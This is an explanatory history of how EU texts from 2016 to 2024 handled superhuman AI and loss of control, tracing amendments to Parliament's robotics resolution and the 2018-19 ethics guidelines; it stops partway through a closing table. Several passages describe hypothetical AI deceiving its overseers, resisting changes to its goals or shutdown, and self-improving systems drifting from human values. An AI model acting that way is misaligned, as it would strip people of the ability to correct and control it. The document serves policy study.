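# Superhuman AI and loss of control in European Union lawmaking, 2016 to 2024

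## How EU law is made and what loss of control means

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It followed eight years of other EU texts: a draft report on robotics in the European Parliament in 2016, a resolution in 2017, ethics guidelines from an expert group in 2019, a legislative proposal in 2021 and several rounds of amendments. These texts mostly cover problems familiar to regulators, such as unsafe products, unfair decisions and misuse of personal data. Some drafters also considered the larger possibility that AI would exceed human abilities and that people would lose control of it. That concern appears in some drafts, disappears from others and returns in different words. To follow it, readers need to know something about how the EU makes law and the several things "control" can mean.

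### Who proposes, amends and adopts

Three institutions make most EU law: the European Commission, which is the EU's executive; the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected; and the Council of the EU, which brings together ministers from the national governments. In the usual procedure, described in the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the Commission proposes a law and the Council and Parliament negotiate and adopt it jointly. According to the European Parliament, this procedure covers 85 policy areas and allows up to three readings of each proposal. Parliament cannot propose a law itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines.

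Within Parliament, a committee takes charge of each proposal and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's report and leads the negotiation on it. Other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the work. Once Parliament and the Council have each settled their position, their negotiators meet the Commission in a closed meeting called a trilogue. They work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's wording and one for the compromise.

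The treaties do not mention trilogues, yet most of the bargaining happens in them. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counted 973 trilogues in the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2024, when Parliament and the Council settled 86% of proposals at first reading. Members can still table amendments when a trilogue deal reaches the full Parliament, but passing one reopens the negotiation with the Council, which gives them a strong reason to leave the deal alone. Parliament's rules do not provide for publication of what negotiators say, and the EU's General Court has criticised the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. Comparing drafts can therefore show that a sentence changed in a trilogue, but often not who wanted the change or why.

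The AI Act went through all of these stages, and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* gives the dates. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The Council agreed its position, or "general approach", in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators held trilogue meetings in five different months of that year and reached a provisional agreement on 9 December. Parliament adopted the law in March 2024 and the Council in May.

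### What each kind of text can do

The legal weight of a statement about losing control of AI depends heavily on the kind of text it appears in. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a regulation binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state (European Union, 2012). The AI Act is a regulation, unlike the earlier texts in this history, which had no such force.

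| Text | Who writes it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-initiative resolution | Parliament | None. Parliament states a view or asks the Commission for a proposal | Robotics resolution, 2017 |
| Expert guidelines | Advisers whom the Commission appoints | None, unless lawmakers later write them into a law | AI ethics guidelines, 2019 |
| Commission proposal | Commission | None yet, though it fixes the structure that the others amend | AI Act proposal, 2021 |
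| Negotiating position | Parliament and Council, each for itself | A mandate for that institution's own negotiators | Council, 2022; Parliament, 2023 |
| Regulation | Parliament and Council together | Binding law across the EU | AI Act, 2024 |

The legal force of a passage also depends on where it appears in a text. An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for it, and continues with articles, which can create duties and rights. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for drafting EU legislation, says that recitals should contain no "normative provisions or political exhortations" and should use non-mandatory language. In *Nilsson* (1998), the European Court of Justice held that a preamble, the part of a law that contains the recitals, "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the articles. Parliament's resolutions also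 have recitals, each beginning with "whereas", but the numbered paragraphs that follow them are not binding either. A warning in a resolution's recital would therefore create no legal duty even if it were moved to those paragraphs.

Whether a right appears in an article or a recital can matter, as a dispute over credit scores shows. The question is whether a company must explain the decision when a computer alone turns down a customer's application. The Commission's 2012 proposal for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) included no right to an explanation. Parliament wrote one into an article, but the Council preferred to mention it in a recital, and the final law of 2016 follows the Council. Article 22 allows people to demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Only recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

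Scholars then argued over whether the right existed. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, one side relied on the rule that recitals are not binding, while Selbst and Powles answered in 2017 that several of the GDPR's articles together required explanations in practice. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Information the firm later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. Her case reached the EU's highest court, which ruled in her favour in February 2025, almost nine years after the GDPR's adoption. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) announced in *Automated credit assessment* that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough.

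The judges cited recital 71, but they based the right on Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A recital can therefore influence a court's ruling, but only when there is an article to interpret. If Article 22 had contained Parliament's original wording, the customer could have invoked a much more direct text.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *How has Parliament responded to the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2024) credits Parliament with later securing an article in the AI Act on the right to an explanation of decisions that rely on "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses. This right is delayed, however, because in July 2026 lawmakers postponed the rules for many of those systems to December 2027.

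### Superhuman AI, loss of control and human oversight

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but they are narrow systems and cannot do other tasks, such as writing a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a human can. Superhuman AI here means AI that exceeds human intellectual ability across most tasks, which some writers call "superintelligence". These terms describe only a system's ability, so people might keep firm control of a superhuman system and lose control of a much weaker one.

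Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares current definitions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a companion to the AI Act, uses a definition close to the one above. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international panel of experts, uses a stricter one, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A system that ignores commands for an hour, until engineers cut its power, might meet the broader definition but would not meet the stricter one.

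Loss of control can also be active or passive. In the active form, an AI system undermines the people in charge of it, for example by deceiving them or resisting changes to its goals. In the passive form, people stop supervising the system in any meaningful way, perhaps because they have come to trust it or because it works too fast for them to follow. Some researchers expect a sudden takeover, and others expect dependence to build up slowly over years. Most treat loss of control as a dangerous state that may lead to harm, but Barrett and colleagues also describe a view on which losing control is itself a harm, whatever happens next.

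Loss of control is different from a machine fault. If a sensor fails and a factory robot strikes a worker, the law has long-standing tools to deal with it, including safety standards, recalls and compensation. The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) kept the two problems in separate recitals, one on fallible code and hacking and another on AI that might outgrow human control. The separation also makes sense on engineering grounds. Traditional safety analysis traces an accident to a defective part, but as Barrett and colleagues point out, an AI system can create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it to.

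Human oversight in EU law is a duty to let a person monitor, override or stop a particular AI system in use. A bank, for example, might have to ensure that staff can reverse an automated refusal of credit. The duty rests on the assumptions that the system will stop when someone stops it, and that the person watching understands enough to know when to do so. In active loss of control, those assumptions fail. Passive loss of control is closer to what an oversight duty can address, since a rule that keeps competent people watching may prevent some of the drift. A law can therefore contain many provisions on oversight without addressing what happens when oversight no longer works.

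### The warnings of 2014 to 2016

Parliament's 2016 draft opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, old stories of creations that turn on their makers. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had brought a newer version of the idea to a wide public with *Superintelligence*, which argues that an AI far more capable than humans would be dangerous even without malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a system that pursued a badly chosen goal would have reason to acquire resources and to keep people from interrupting it. Bostrom concluded that people need to solve the problem of control before such a system exists, because they may not get a second attempt.

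Elon Musk, speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". Later that year, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete with AI and would be superseded. *Robots and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Electronics360, likened his remark to a line from *The Terminator*. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in early 2015 that he shared the concern. In a milder open letter from the same period, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, stressed the benefits of AI as well as the dangers and asked for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want.

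Newspaper coverage also shifted. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), paid workers labelled more than 8,000 paragraphs on AI and robots from 30 years of the *New York Times*. The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. The theme was still rare, with 231 mentions over the whole period, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout.

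The clearest link between these warnings and the drafting in Brussels is *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study that Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee commissioned on its own draft report. It names Gates, Hawking and Musk and connects their warnings directly to the draft's recital on AI surpassing human intellect. Nevejans blames Western myths for public unease about robots and worries that the phrase "smart robot" could hold back the industry, but concedes that the recent warnings had revived old fears "not without justification".

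The study dates from October 2016, five months after the draft, so it shows how an expert adviser read the recital but not where the recital came from. The rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, gave a different account of the report's origins in an interview, *A European perspective on robot law* (Weng, 2016). She called RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project on regulating robots, the cornerstone of Parliament's work and did not mention Hawking, Musk or Gates. The interview was mostly about liability, testing and a proposed EU agency, so the omission proves little. The safest reading is that their warnings were common knowledge in Brussels by 2016 and made a sentence about human survival easier to write. Soon afterwards, Verhofstadt (2017), a senior member of Parliament, quoted Hawking on the chance that AI might destroy humanity while calling for European rules on robotics.

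### Four questions to ask of each text

Texts as different as a resolution and a regulation are hard to compare sentence by sentence. The same four questions can be put to all of them:

1. Does the text state that AI may surpass humans?
2. Does it state that people may lose control of AI?
3. How bad would that be, according to the drafters?
4. Does the text require anyone to do anything about it?

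The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. A text may warn about human survival without imposing any duty. Another may place a strict duty on developers, based on a vague phrase about "control", and never mention superhuman AI. In an EU law, a recital can be enough to answer the first three questions, but the answer to the fourth is yes only if an article imposes the duty.

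A concern can be dropped or weakened between drafts in three ways. Drafters can delete it, which is easy to spot by comparing the two versions. Less obviously, they can keep the sentence but place the danger in a distant future, so that nobody has a reason to act on it yet. Or they can replace the concern with a milder duty, as when a fear that humanity could lose control of AI becomes a requirement that an employee be able to switch off one product. This can be a gain, because a regulator can enforce a rule about an off switch but not a warning about the fate of the species, though the rule addresses a different problem.

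A missing sentence also doesn't show what its editors believed. They may have thought the danger was imaginary, or thought it was real but saw no way to legislate for it. If the text is a law, they may just have been following the drafting manual, which doesn't allow exhortations in recitals.

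## Parliament's robotics resolution, 2016 to 2017

The robotics resolution began as a project about liability. In January 2015 Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group, with members from three other committees, to draft civil law rules on robots and AI. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, became the rapporteur and presented a 22-page draft report on 31 May 2016. Most of it deals with practical legal questions, such as who pays when a robot injures someone, who owns the data it collects, and where companies may test driverless cars. One recital goes much further, and readers can trace its wording almost word by word because the draft, the amendments, the committee's final report and the adopted resolution are all public.

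### The warning in Delvaux's draft

The European Parliament's draft lists its concerns in roughly ascending order of seriousness, starting with jobs, then unsafe or hacked machines, personal data and human dignity. In the last, Recital I, Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". Unless people prepared for it, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps, as a result, its ability to direct its own future and "to ensure the survival of the species".

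Delvaux worded the sentence cautiously, calling the whole scenario a possibility and putting "could" or "perhaps" before each step, from superior ability to lost control and then to extinction. The danger also depended on a lack of preparation. For a legislature, this condition is the most important part of the sentence because it implies that people can prevent the harm if they act in time.

Yet the draft does very little to prepare for superhuman AI. Its explanatory statement goes through the main themes one by one and never returns to the subject. In paragraph 25, Parliament would ask the Commission for a law on legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, or until about 2031. Superhuman AI that arrived after "a few decades" would probably have come too late for that law. The closest the draft comes to a response is a request in the same paragraph that the Commission update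 the rules once developers could build robots more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016.

Other provisions concern control only in the everyday sense. An annex contains a model licence under which designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as long as these fit reasonable design objectives. The annex also contains a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, which calls reversibility, the ability to undo a robot's last actions, a necessary condition of controllability. These rules are sensible for a care robot or a delivery drone, but they assume that the machine will obey the switch, and recital I casts doubt on that assumption. The draft's definition of a "smart robot" also required a physical support, so a superhuman program running on remote servers would probably not have counted as one.

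Delvaux had therefore written a grave warning on which no numbered paragraph depended. Members could remove it without having to change anything else.

### Five amendments to one sentence

Parltrack, an independent website that collects Parliament's records, counts 926 amendments to the draft report and to other committees' opinions on it. Five of them concern recital I. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a list dated 26 October 2016, prints the old and new wording side by side but gives no reasons for the five.

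| Version | When AI could surpass humans | Threat to control and survival | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | "within the space of a few decades" | Yes, "if not prepared for" | |
| Amendment 60: Schaake, Kallas, van Miltenburg | Deleted | Deleted | Removes the whole recital |
| Amendment 61: Voss | Within a few decades | Deleted | |
| Amendment 62: Dzhambazki | Within a few decades | Yes, "if not closely monitored" | The threat arises "at some future point" |
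| Amendment 63: Marias | Within a few decades | Yes, "if not prepared for" | AI surpasses humans only "to some degree" |
| Amendment 64: Delvaux | "in a long-term perspective" | Yes, "if not prepared for" | |
| Adopted recital P, February 2017 | "in the long-term" | Deleted | |

Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all liberals, wanted to delete the recital. Judging by their other amendments, they seem to have wanted a text about systems already in use. They tried to remove the opening lines about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, and to replace a sentence about humankind on the threshold of a new era with one about production costs, fundamental rights and the rule of law. They also proposed a new recital on discrimination, due process and transparency in machine learning. Concern for industry may have been another motive. Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia,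 was the rapporteur for the Industry Committee's opinion on the report, which is largely about competitiveness.

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who later wrote a report on AI for Parliament, proposed an amendment that kept the claim that AI could surpass humans within decades but deleted the consequences. In English translation, the amended recital breaks off mid-phrase, with AI surpassing human capacity "in a manner". In neighbouring recitals, Voss proposed replacing open questions about data with a reference to the General Data Protection Regulation, and worries about the "soft impacts" of care robots with a statement that human dignity is inviolable. He proposed no replacement for the passage on the survival of the species, perhaps because existing law offered nothing comparable to cite.

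The three remaining amendments all kept the warning. Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian member and the shadow rapporteur for the European Conservatives and Reformists, replaced preparation with close monitoring. Monitoring is more specific but requires less, since officials can watch a problem develop without planning for it. Notis Marias, a Greek member, only narrowed the claim about how far AI might surpass people. He also proposed a separate recital that cited Stephen Hawking's objections to AI. This is direct evidence that at least one member had the 2014 warnings in mind while amending the report, although it does not show that Delvaux had them in mind while drafting it.

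In October 2016 Delvaux, the rapporteur, proposed an amendment that kept the draft's warning about human survival and changed only its timing. Rapporteurs can amend their own drafts, and Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 19 amendments in Delvaux's name. The new phrase, "in a long-term perspective", gave no date. That made the warning easier to defend, because nobody can prove such a forecast wrong, but it also gave the Commission less reason to hurry.

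### The sentence that Parliament adopted

The committee approved its report, which no longer contained the warning, on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The new version is recital Q in Delvaux (2017), *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The full Parliament kept the wording, but it became recital P in the adopted resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017), because members had removed an earlier recital about job losses. According to recital P, AI might "surpass human intellectual capacity" at some point "in the long-term".

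This sentence matches the amendments from Voss and Delvaux combined. It ends where Voss's version ended and puts superhuman AI in the long term, as Delvaux had proposed. The wording suggests that the committee combined the two, but there is another possible explanation. Committees often merge competing amendments into a compromise that the rapporteur negotiates with the shadow rapporteurs, and the liberals who wanted to delete the recital may have settled for a shorter one, which would have produced the same text. It is more certain that the committee made the cut between late October and mid-January.

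Together, the two amendments removed more than either would have alone. Under Voss's wording, Parliament would have told the Commission to expect superhuman AI within a few decades, which is startling even without a stated danger. Under Delvaux's, it would have described a distant threat to the human species. The adopted recital describes a distant event and mentions no consequences. It also drops the condition about preparation, so a reader cannot tell whether Parliament thought superhuman AI would be good or bad, or whether anyone should act on the prospect.

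### Other cuts, and what remained

The committee also removed the draft's most hopeful prediction, Delvaux's phrase "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. Delvaux, Marias and Dzhambazki each proposed deleting the phrase, and Eleftherios Synadinos, another Greek member, wanted to qualify it as a theoretical possibility. The adopted text is more measured about the long term. A recital based on another of Dzhambazki's amendments mentions both "economic advantages" from autonomous machines and "a variety of concerns" about their effects on society.

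The adopted resolution also left out the draft's reference to self-aware robots. The draft had cited the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. It treated these laws as addressed to robots' designers, makers and operators until robots became self-aware, "if ever". Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni, of the centre-right European People's Party, proposed removing the reference to self-awareness and mentioning robots with built-in autonomy and the ability to learn. The adopted recital includes both changes.

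These changes suggest a fairly innocent explanation for the loss of the warning: members wanted less speculation about the distant future, whether hopeful or frightening. But the committee was inconsistent, keeping the references to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem despite two amendments to delete them, as well as the idea that robots might one day become legal persons.

Some less noticeable edits also narrowed the resolution's view of the future. The draft called it vital for lawmakers to consider all the implications of AI, but the final text has them consider its "legal and ethical implications and effects, without stifling innovation". Paragraph 51 repeats the draft's request for a law covering the next 10 to 15 years but omits the request to update the law when robots became unexpectedly autonomous. Parliament dropped both the warning about AI that might outgrow human control and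 the only provision that would have prompted a review if machines advanced faster than expected.

Elsewhere, the resolution placed more emphasis on long-term risk than the draft had. The draft had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification" of their outcomes. Paragraph 7 of the final text asks the Commission and national governments to stimulate research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" and to start a public dialogue about the technology as soon as possible. The request for a dialogue closely follows the Employment Committee's opinion. Paragraph 7 also calls for safety evaluations before products reach the market, in line with the precautionary principle. These measures are a modest form of the preparation that recital I had implied, but the final text does not identify losing control of AI as one of the risks to study.

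Parliament kept the word "control" and in one respect strengthened it. In paragraph 3, which has no counterpart in the draft, Parliament called it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". Two other committees had asked for something similar. The Civil Liberties Committee wrote in its opinion that a robot must obey a human being and remain under human control, and it mentioned systems that might learn to modify themselves. The Employment Committee wanted design processes that ensured human control and made a robot's operations reversible. The phrase "at all times" does not appear in this sense in any of the six committee opinions, so its author is unknown.

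Read literally, paragraph 3 is more demanding than the sentence the committee had cut. Recital I warned that people might lose control, whereas paragraph 3 calls for a guarantee that they never will. That would mean nobody should build a machine they cannot guarantee to control, which would already have been a radical position in 2017. The rest of the paragraph suggests a more ordinary meaning. It says that robots should complement people instead of replacing them, and warns that children, elderly people and people with disabilities may become emotionally attached to robots. It does not explain why control might fail, who should secure it, or what should happen if nobody can.

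The adopted recital on superhuman AI does not mention control. The next recital does, but it covers a much narrower kind, human control of automated decisions by businesses, courts and public authorities, such as a decision about a loan or a permit. It calls for "the possibility of human control and verification" in the process. Max Andersson, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, had proposed it as an addition directly after recital I. It deals with a real problem, and nobody presented it as a substitute for control of superhuman AI. Later EU texts would include much more about this kind of control than about the kind in Delvaux's draft.

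Delvaux also secured a demand for transparency. Under paragraph 12, it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form people can understand, and advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records the logic behind their decisions. If developers could meet that standard, they would more easily notice a system escaping their control. But Parliament did not say what should happen to a system that falls short of it.

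### The vote and the missing explanation

Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by more than three to one, but its own records differ on the exact result. *Civil law rules on robotics*, the summary in Parliament's official procedure file, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Parliament's French press release gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The news service Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) and Insurance Journal (2017) give the same three figures as the press release, and the German broadcaster DW also reported 396 to 123. These outlets may all have relied on Parliament's announcement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent reports would be. The figures from the time of the vote are still the better choice, and the summary may contain an error.

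Members did not hold a recorded vote on the sentence about superhuman AI in recital Q. According to Parltrack's list, they requested roll calls on nine of the committee's other recitals. The sentence was apparently uncontroversial by the time the report reached the full Parliament.

The public argument was about work. Delvaux's draft had proposed that governments seriously consider a general basic income, and the committee's report had raised the possibility of a tax on the work of robots. The final resolution included neither idea. Delvaux complained afterwards that lawmakers had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market", as Insurance Journal reported, and on Twitter blamed a "coalition of the right", according to Agence Europe. Delvaux's published complaints do not mention the warning about human survival. Delvaux may have considered its loss minor compared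 with the defeat on jobs, or may have accepted it weeks earlier to secure a majority in committee.

The plenary debate took place the day before the vote. Members called for a proper examination of the labour market and of liability, according to *Civil law rules on robotics*, a short account of the debate in The Parliament Magazine. Delvaux began by insisting that robots are not human beings and that nobody meant to treat them as human, then stressed that Europe must stay competitive.

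The European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017) records three members' spoken explanations of their votes. Alex Mayer, a British socialist, had visited robotics researchers at Cranfield University and wanted legislation to keep pace with them. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian socialist, announced "a discussion of the future of mankind" but spoke mainly about compensation for accidents. Branislav Škripek, a Slovak conservative, feared for jobs in Slovakia and objected to giving human rights to AI. Škripek also demanded that companies and scientists take responsibility for robotisation and that a human decision always be behind it. This demand came closest to the subject of control, but Škripek did not mention machines that surpass people.

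The list of amendments and these accounts of the debate and the vote contain no reason for the cut. Members may have thought the scenario implausible, embarrassing in a text about insurance and driverless cars, or outside the scope of civil law. All three explanations are consistent with the amendments, but no member's statement supports any of them.

### The Nevejans study and electronic persons

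The committee had expert advice on the recital, since the study by Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, appeared in the same month as the list of amendments. Nevejans endorsed the draft's point about control and proposed strict control of research on robots that could replicate themselves, a danger the AI Act of 2024 also mentions. Nevejans rejected the draft's use of Asimov's laws and its suggestion that robots might become legal persons.

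The committee did nearly the opposite of what Nevejans's study advised. It cut the warning that Nevejans had supported, and kept both Asimov's laws and the idea of robot personhood. It added human control "at all times", which is in the spirit of the study, but the final text's numbered paragraphs on research contain no proposal on self-replication. Members probably had reasons other than their own expert's advice for shortening recital I.

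Personhood, which became the most disputed idea in the resolution, began as a response to a practical problem with liability. Under the EU's product liability rules of 1985, injured people had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two. A care robot might learn, over months in one patient's home, to lift people in a new way, and then drop someone. The robot may have had no defect when it left the factory, and its owner may have followed every instruction. Delvaux argued in the draft that in such cases the traditional rules might fail to identify anyone who has to pay.

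To fill this gap, the draft offered the Commission several options that could be combined. Producers or owners would take out compulsory insurance, as drivers do, and a fund would cover uninsured damage. A robot could also have its own fund, which people might pay into for its services, and a registration number that would let victims find the fund. Contributors to the fund could have their liability limited. The last option was to give the most sophisticated robots a legal status as "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including the duty to make good any damage they caused. Such a robot would resemble a small company, with its own assets and debts and an entry in a public register.

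Mamikins defended robot personhood in the plenary as a way to compensate victims when no human could be held fully responsible. But insurance and a fund can pay victims without creating a new kind of person. Personhood would allow the robot itself, rather than the manufacturer, to owe the money. A company that expected its robots to cause expensive accidents might find this attractive, especially if the robot's fund were too small to cover them.

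The draft's general rule on liability made this problem worse, because it lowered the responsibility of other parties as a robot's autonomy or ability to learn increased. Combined with recital I, this would have had the perverse result that the closer a machine came to escaping human control, the less its makers owed for what it did. Parliament changed the rule in paragraph 56 of its resolution, which says that the greater a robot's autonomy and the longer its training, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be", and that for the present responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. This may be the most useful change in the resolution for the control of advanced AI, since it would give the people who train a system a financial reason to keep it under control. Like the rest of the resolution, however, it was only a recommendation.

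Parliament kept the proposal for electronic persons but weakened it. It asked the Commission to consider the status "in the long run", left out the phrase about specific rights and obligations, and said only that the status might apply to robots' autonomous decisions. Delvaux had already proposed deleting a claim in the recitals that the legal status of robots was an increasingly urgent question. Members made the idea easier to accept by moving it further into the future, as they had with superhuman AI. They kept the purpose of electronic personhood, which was to pay damages, but removed any reason to care about the arrival of superhuman AI.

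### The response from Brussels and from experts

The Commission replied to the resolution in writing, in a document Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310. No directive on civil law rules for robotics followed. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other interest groups and advises the EU institutions, soon addressed the subject Parliament had avoided. On 31 May 2017, a year after Delvaux's draft, it adopted an opinion called *Artificial intelligence*. The committee asked for a "human-in-command" approach, in which machines remain machines and people keep control of them at all times. This wording is close to Parliament's paragraph 3, but the committee also named superintelligence as one of eleven areas in which AI raises concerns for society, alongside safety, privacy,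 work and warfare. It opposed any legal status for robots or AI because of moral hazard, the risk that people take less care when someone else bears the cost.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter opposing electronic personhood. They argued that its supporters overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and had based their view of robots on science fiction and sensational news reports. They also argued that giving robots the kind of legal personhood people have would let them claim human rights such as dignity and fair pay, while giving them the kind companies have would solve nothing, because humans would still have to represent and direct them.

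The letter's complaint about exaggeration was directed at electronic personhood, but it could also have applied to Delvaux's original recital. However, a machine can be dangerous without being a legal person, and Nevejans had accepted the need for control while rejecting the legal status. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and the AI Act does not include it.

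## The Commission's expert group on AI ethics, 2018 to 2019

In April 2018, the same month as the open letter against electronic personhood, the European Commission published its first strategy on AI and promised ethics guidelines. It assigned the guidelines to an independent panel, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which first met in June. Parliament had called for human control over machines "at all times" without explaining why control might fail. The group's public draft of December 2018 says it might fail because an AI system that redesigns itself might lose the values its makers gave it. The final guidelines of April 2019 omit this explanation but keep a short passage on long-term dangers.

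### Fifty-two members and a consensus rule

The Commission wanted a group that mixed interests as well as expertise. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, according to slides for a talk by Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented European universities (European Parliament, 2019). Only four members were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, an article on the website of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, also count 23 company members, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations brings their count to 26, half of the group. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

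Nathalie Smuha, the group's coordinator at the Commission, describes how the group worked in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Members adopted documents by consensus and would vote only if consensus was impossible. Anyone who disagreed could withhold their signature and write a dissenting opinion. The group had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it, while also preparing a second document on policy and investment.

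The guidelines were not binding, but they had a good chance of influencing later law. The Commission endorsed them on the day they appeared, and it had also asked the group to advise on binding rules. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) centres on seven requirements, beginning with "human agency and oversight". Recital 27 of the AI Act recalls all seven as non-binding principles, and the Act's articles turn several, including oversight, into duties for some systems. The group's requirements could therefore become law fairly directly, but both versions of the guidelines put the passage on long-term dangers in a separate list of concerns.

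### "Potential longer-term concerns"

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) has a section on five "critical concerns". Four involve technology that companies, governments or armies were already using or developing: identification of people without their consent, AI that passes for human, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, is titled "Potential longer-term concerns". In a notice above the whole section, the group says its members disagreed about it. In a second notice, for section 5.5 alone, the group calls that part "highly controversial" and asks the public for comments.

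The expert group makes its argument in only a few sentences. It first concedes that all current AI is "domain-specific" and needs trained people to specify its targets. It then identifies some longer-term concerns that are "by their very nature speculative". The probability of such scenarios may be very low, the group writes, but the harm could in some cases be very high. It concludes that Europe should keep these possibilities under consideration and spend money on reducing uncertainty about them.

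This is a common way to reason about rare disasters. If the expected harm of an event is its probability multiplied by the damage, a one-in-10,000 chance of 500 million deaths is as bad as 50,000 certain deaths. But this calculation needs a probability, and according to a footnote, science cannot compute one for "black swans", which are very rare events with a high impact. The argument can also be too broad, because it applies to almost any imaginable catastrophe that would do enough damage and that nobody can rule out. The draft partly avoids this objection because its proposal is modest. It calls for research into how serious the risks are, which is easier to justify than restrictions based on an unknown probability.

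Section 5.5 gives three examples, each with a footnote, and they are quite different problems:

- **Artificial consciousness** means AI that has subjective experiences. The footnote's main worry is about harm to the machines, since people might create large amounts of suffering in them.
- **Artificial moral agents** are systems that form their own moral judgements and act on them. They could make it harder to keep responsibility in human hands.
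- **Recursively self-improving AGI** is general AI that builds a more powerful successor, which may build another in turn. It might stop sharing human values.

Only the last is mainly about loss of control as researchers now use the term. Grouping it with machine consciousness probably made it easier to dismiss, since a reader who found conscious computers absurd might reject the whole passage. The draft says that all three "still seem to belong to the very distant future".

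### How a system could lose its values

Footnote 20 explains the danger of self-improving AGI. If engineers gave a general AI system humane goals and it then designed a more capable system without supervision, the second system's goals would depend on how well the first passed them on. Each later generation would be another step removed from human designers. The group therefore warned that such an AI might "lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had implemented those values carefully. Neither the permanence of its goals nor their agreement with human values "would be assured" through such a complex process.

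Small errors could add up over generations of AI systems, so good work on the first system might not be enough. For example, if each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its values intact, the chance that they would survive 50 generations would be about 61%, and 100 generations about 37%. The draft contains no such calculation, and nobody knows the real figures.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a different and better-known warning, that a machine would hold on to a badly chosen goal. Bostrom argued that a capable system would usually try to protect its goals from change. If so, an AI with good values would have a reason to build successors that shared them, and footnote 20 may be too pessimistic. But the AI might not know how to build its values into a more powerful system, and it might improve itself quickly, before it or anyone else had worked out how.

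The footnote is also more pessimistic in one way than the warning that Parliament removed in 2017. Mady Delvaux's draft recital had made the danger depend on a failure to prepare, whereas the expert group suggested that careful preparation by designers might fail too. But the group did not mention human survival, and it called the potential harm "very high" without specifying what it would be.

The footnote gives little practical advice. It concludes that research on self-improving AGI should follow "safety conditions" and the ethics of risk, but does not specify the conditions or who would check them. It exempts current systems that merely learn from experience. Another difficulty is that the draft's glossary defines AI as "systems designed by humans", which would not strictly fit an AI designed by another AI.

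### What remained in April 2019

The final guidelines move the critical concerns from the first chapter to a closing section, after the practical checklist. The passage on longer-term concerns remains but is shorter and more guarded.

| Part of the passage | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of disagreement | "Highly controversial"; no agreement reached | Removed |
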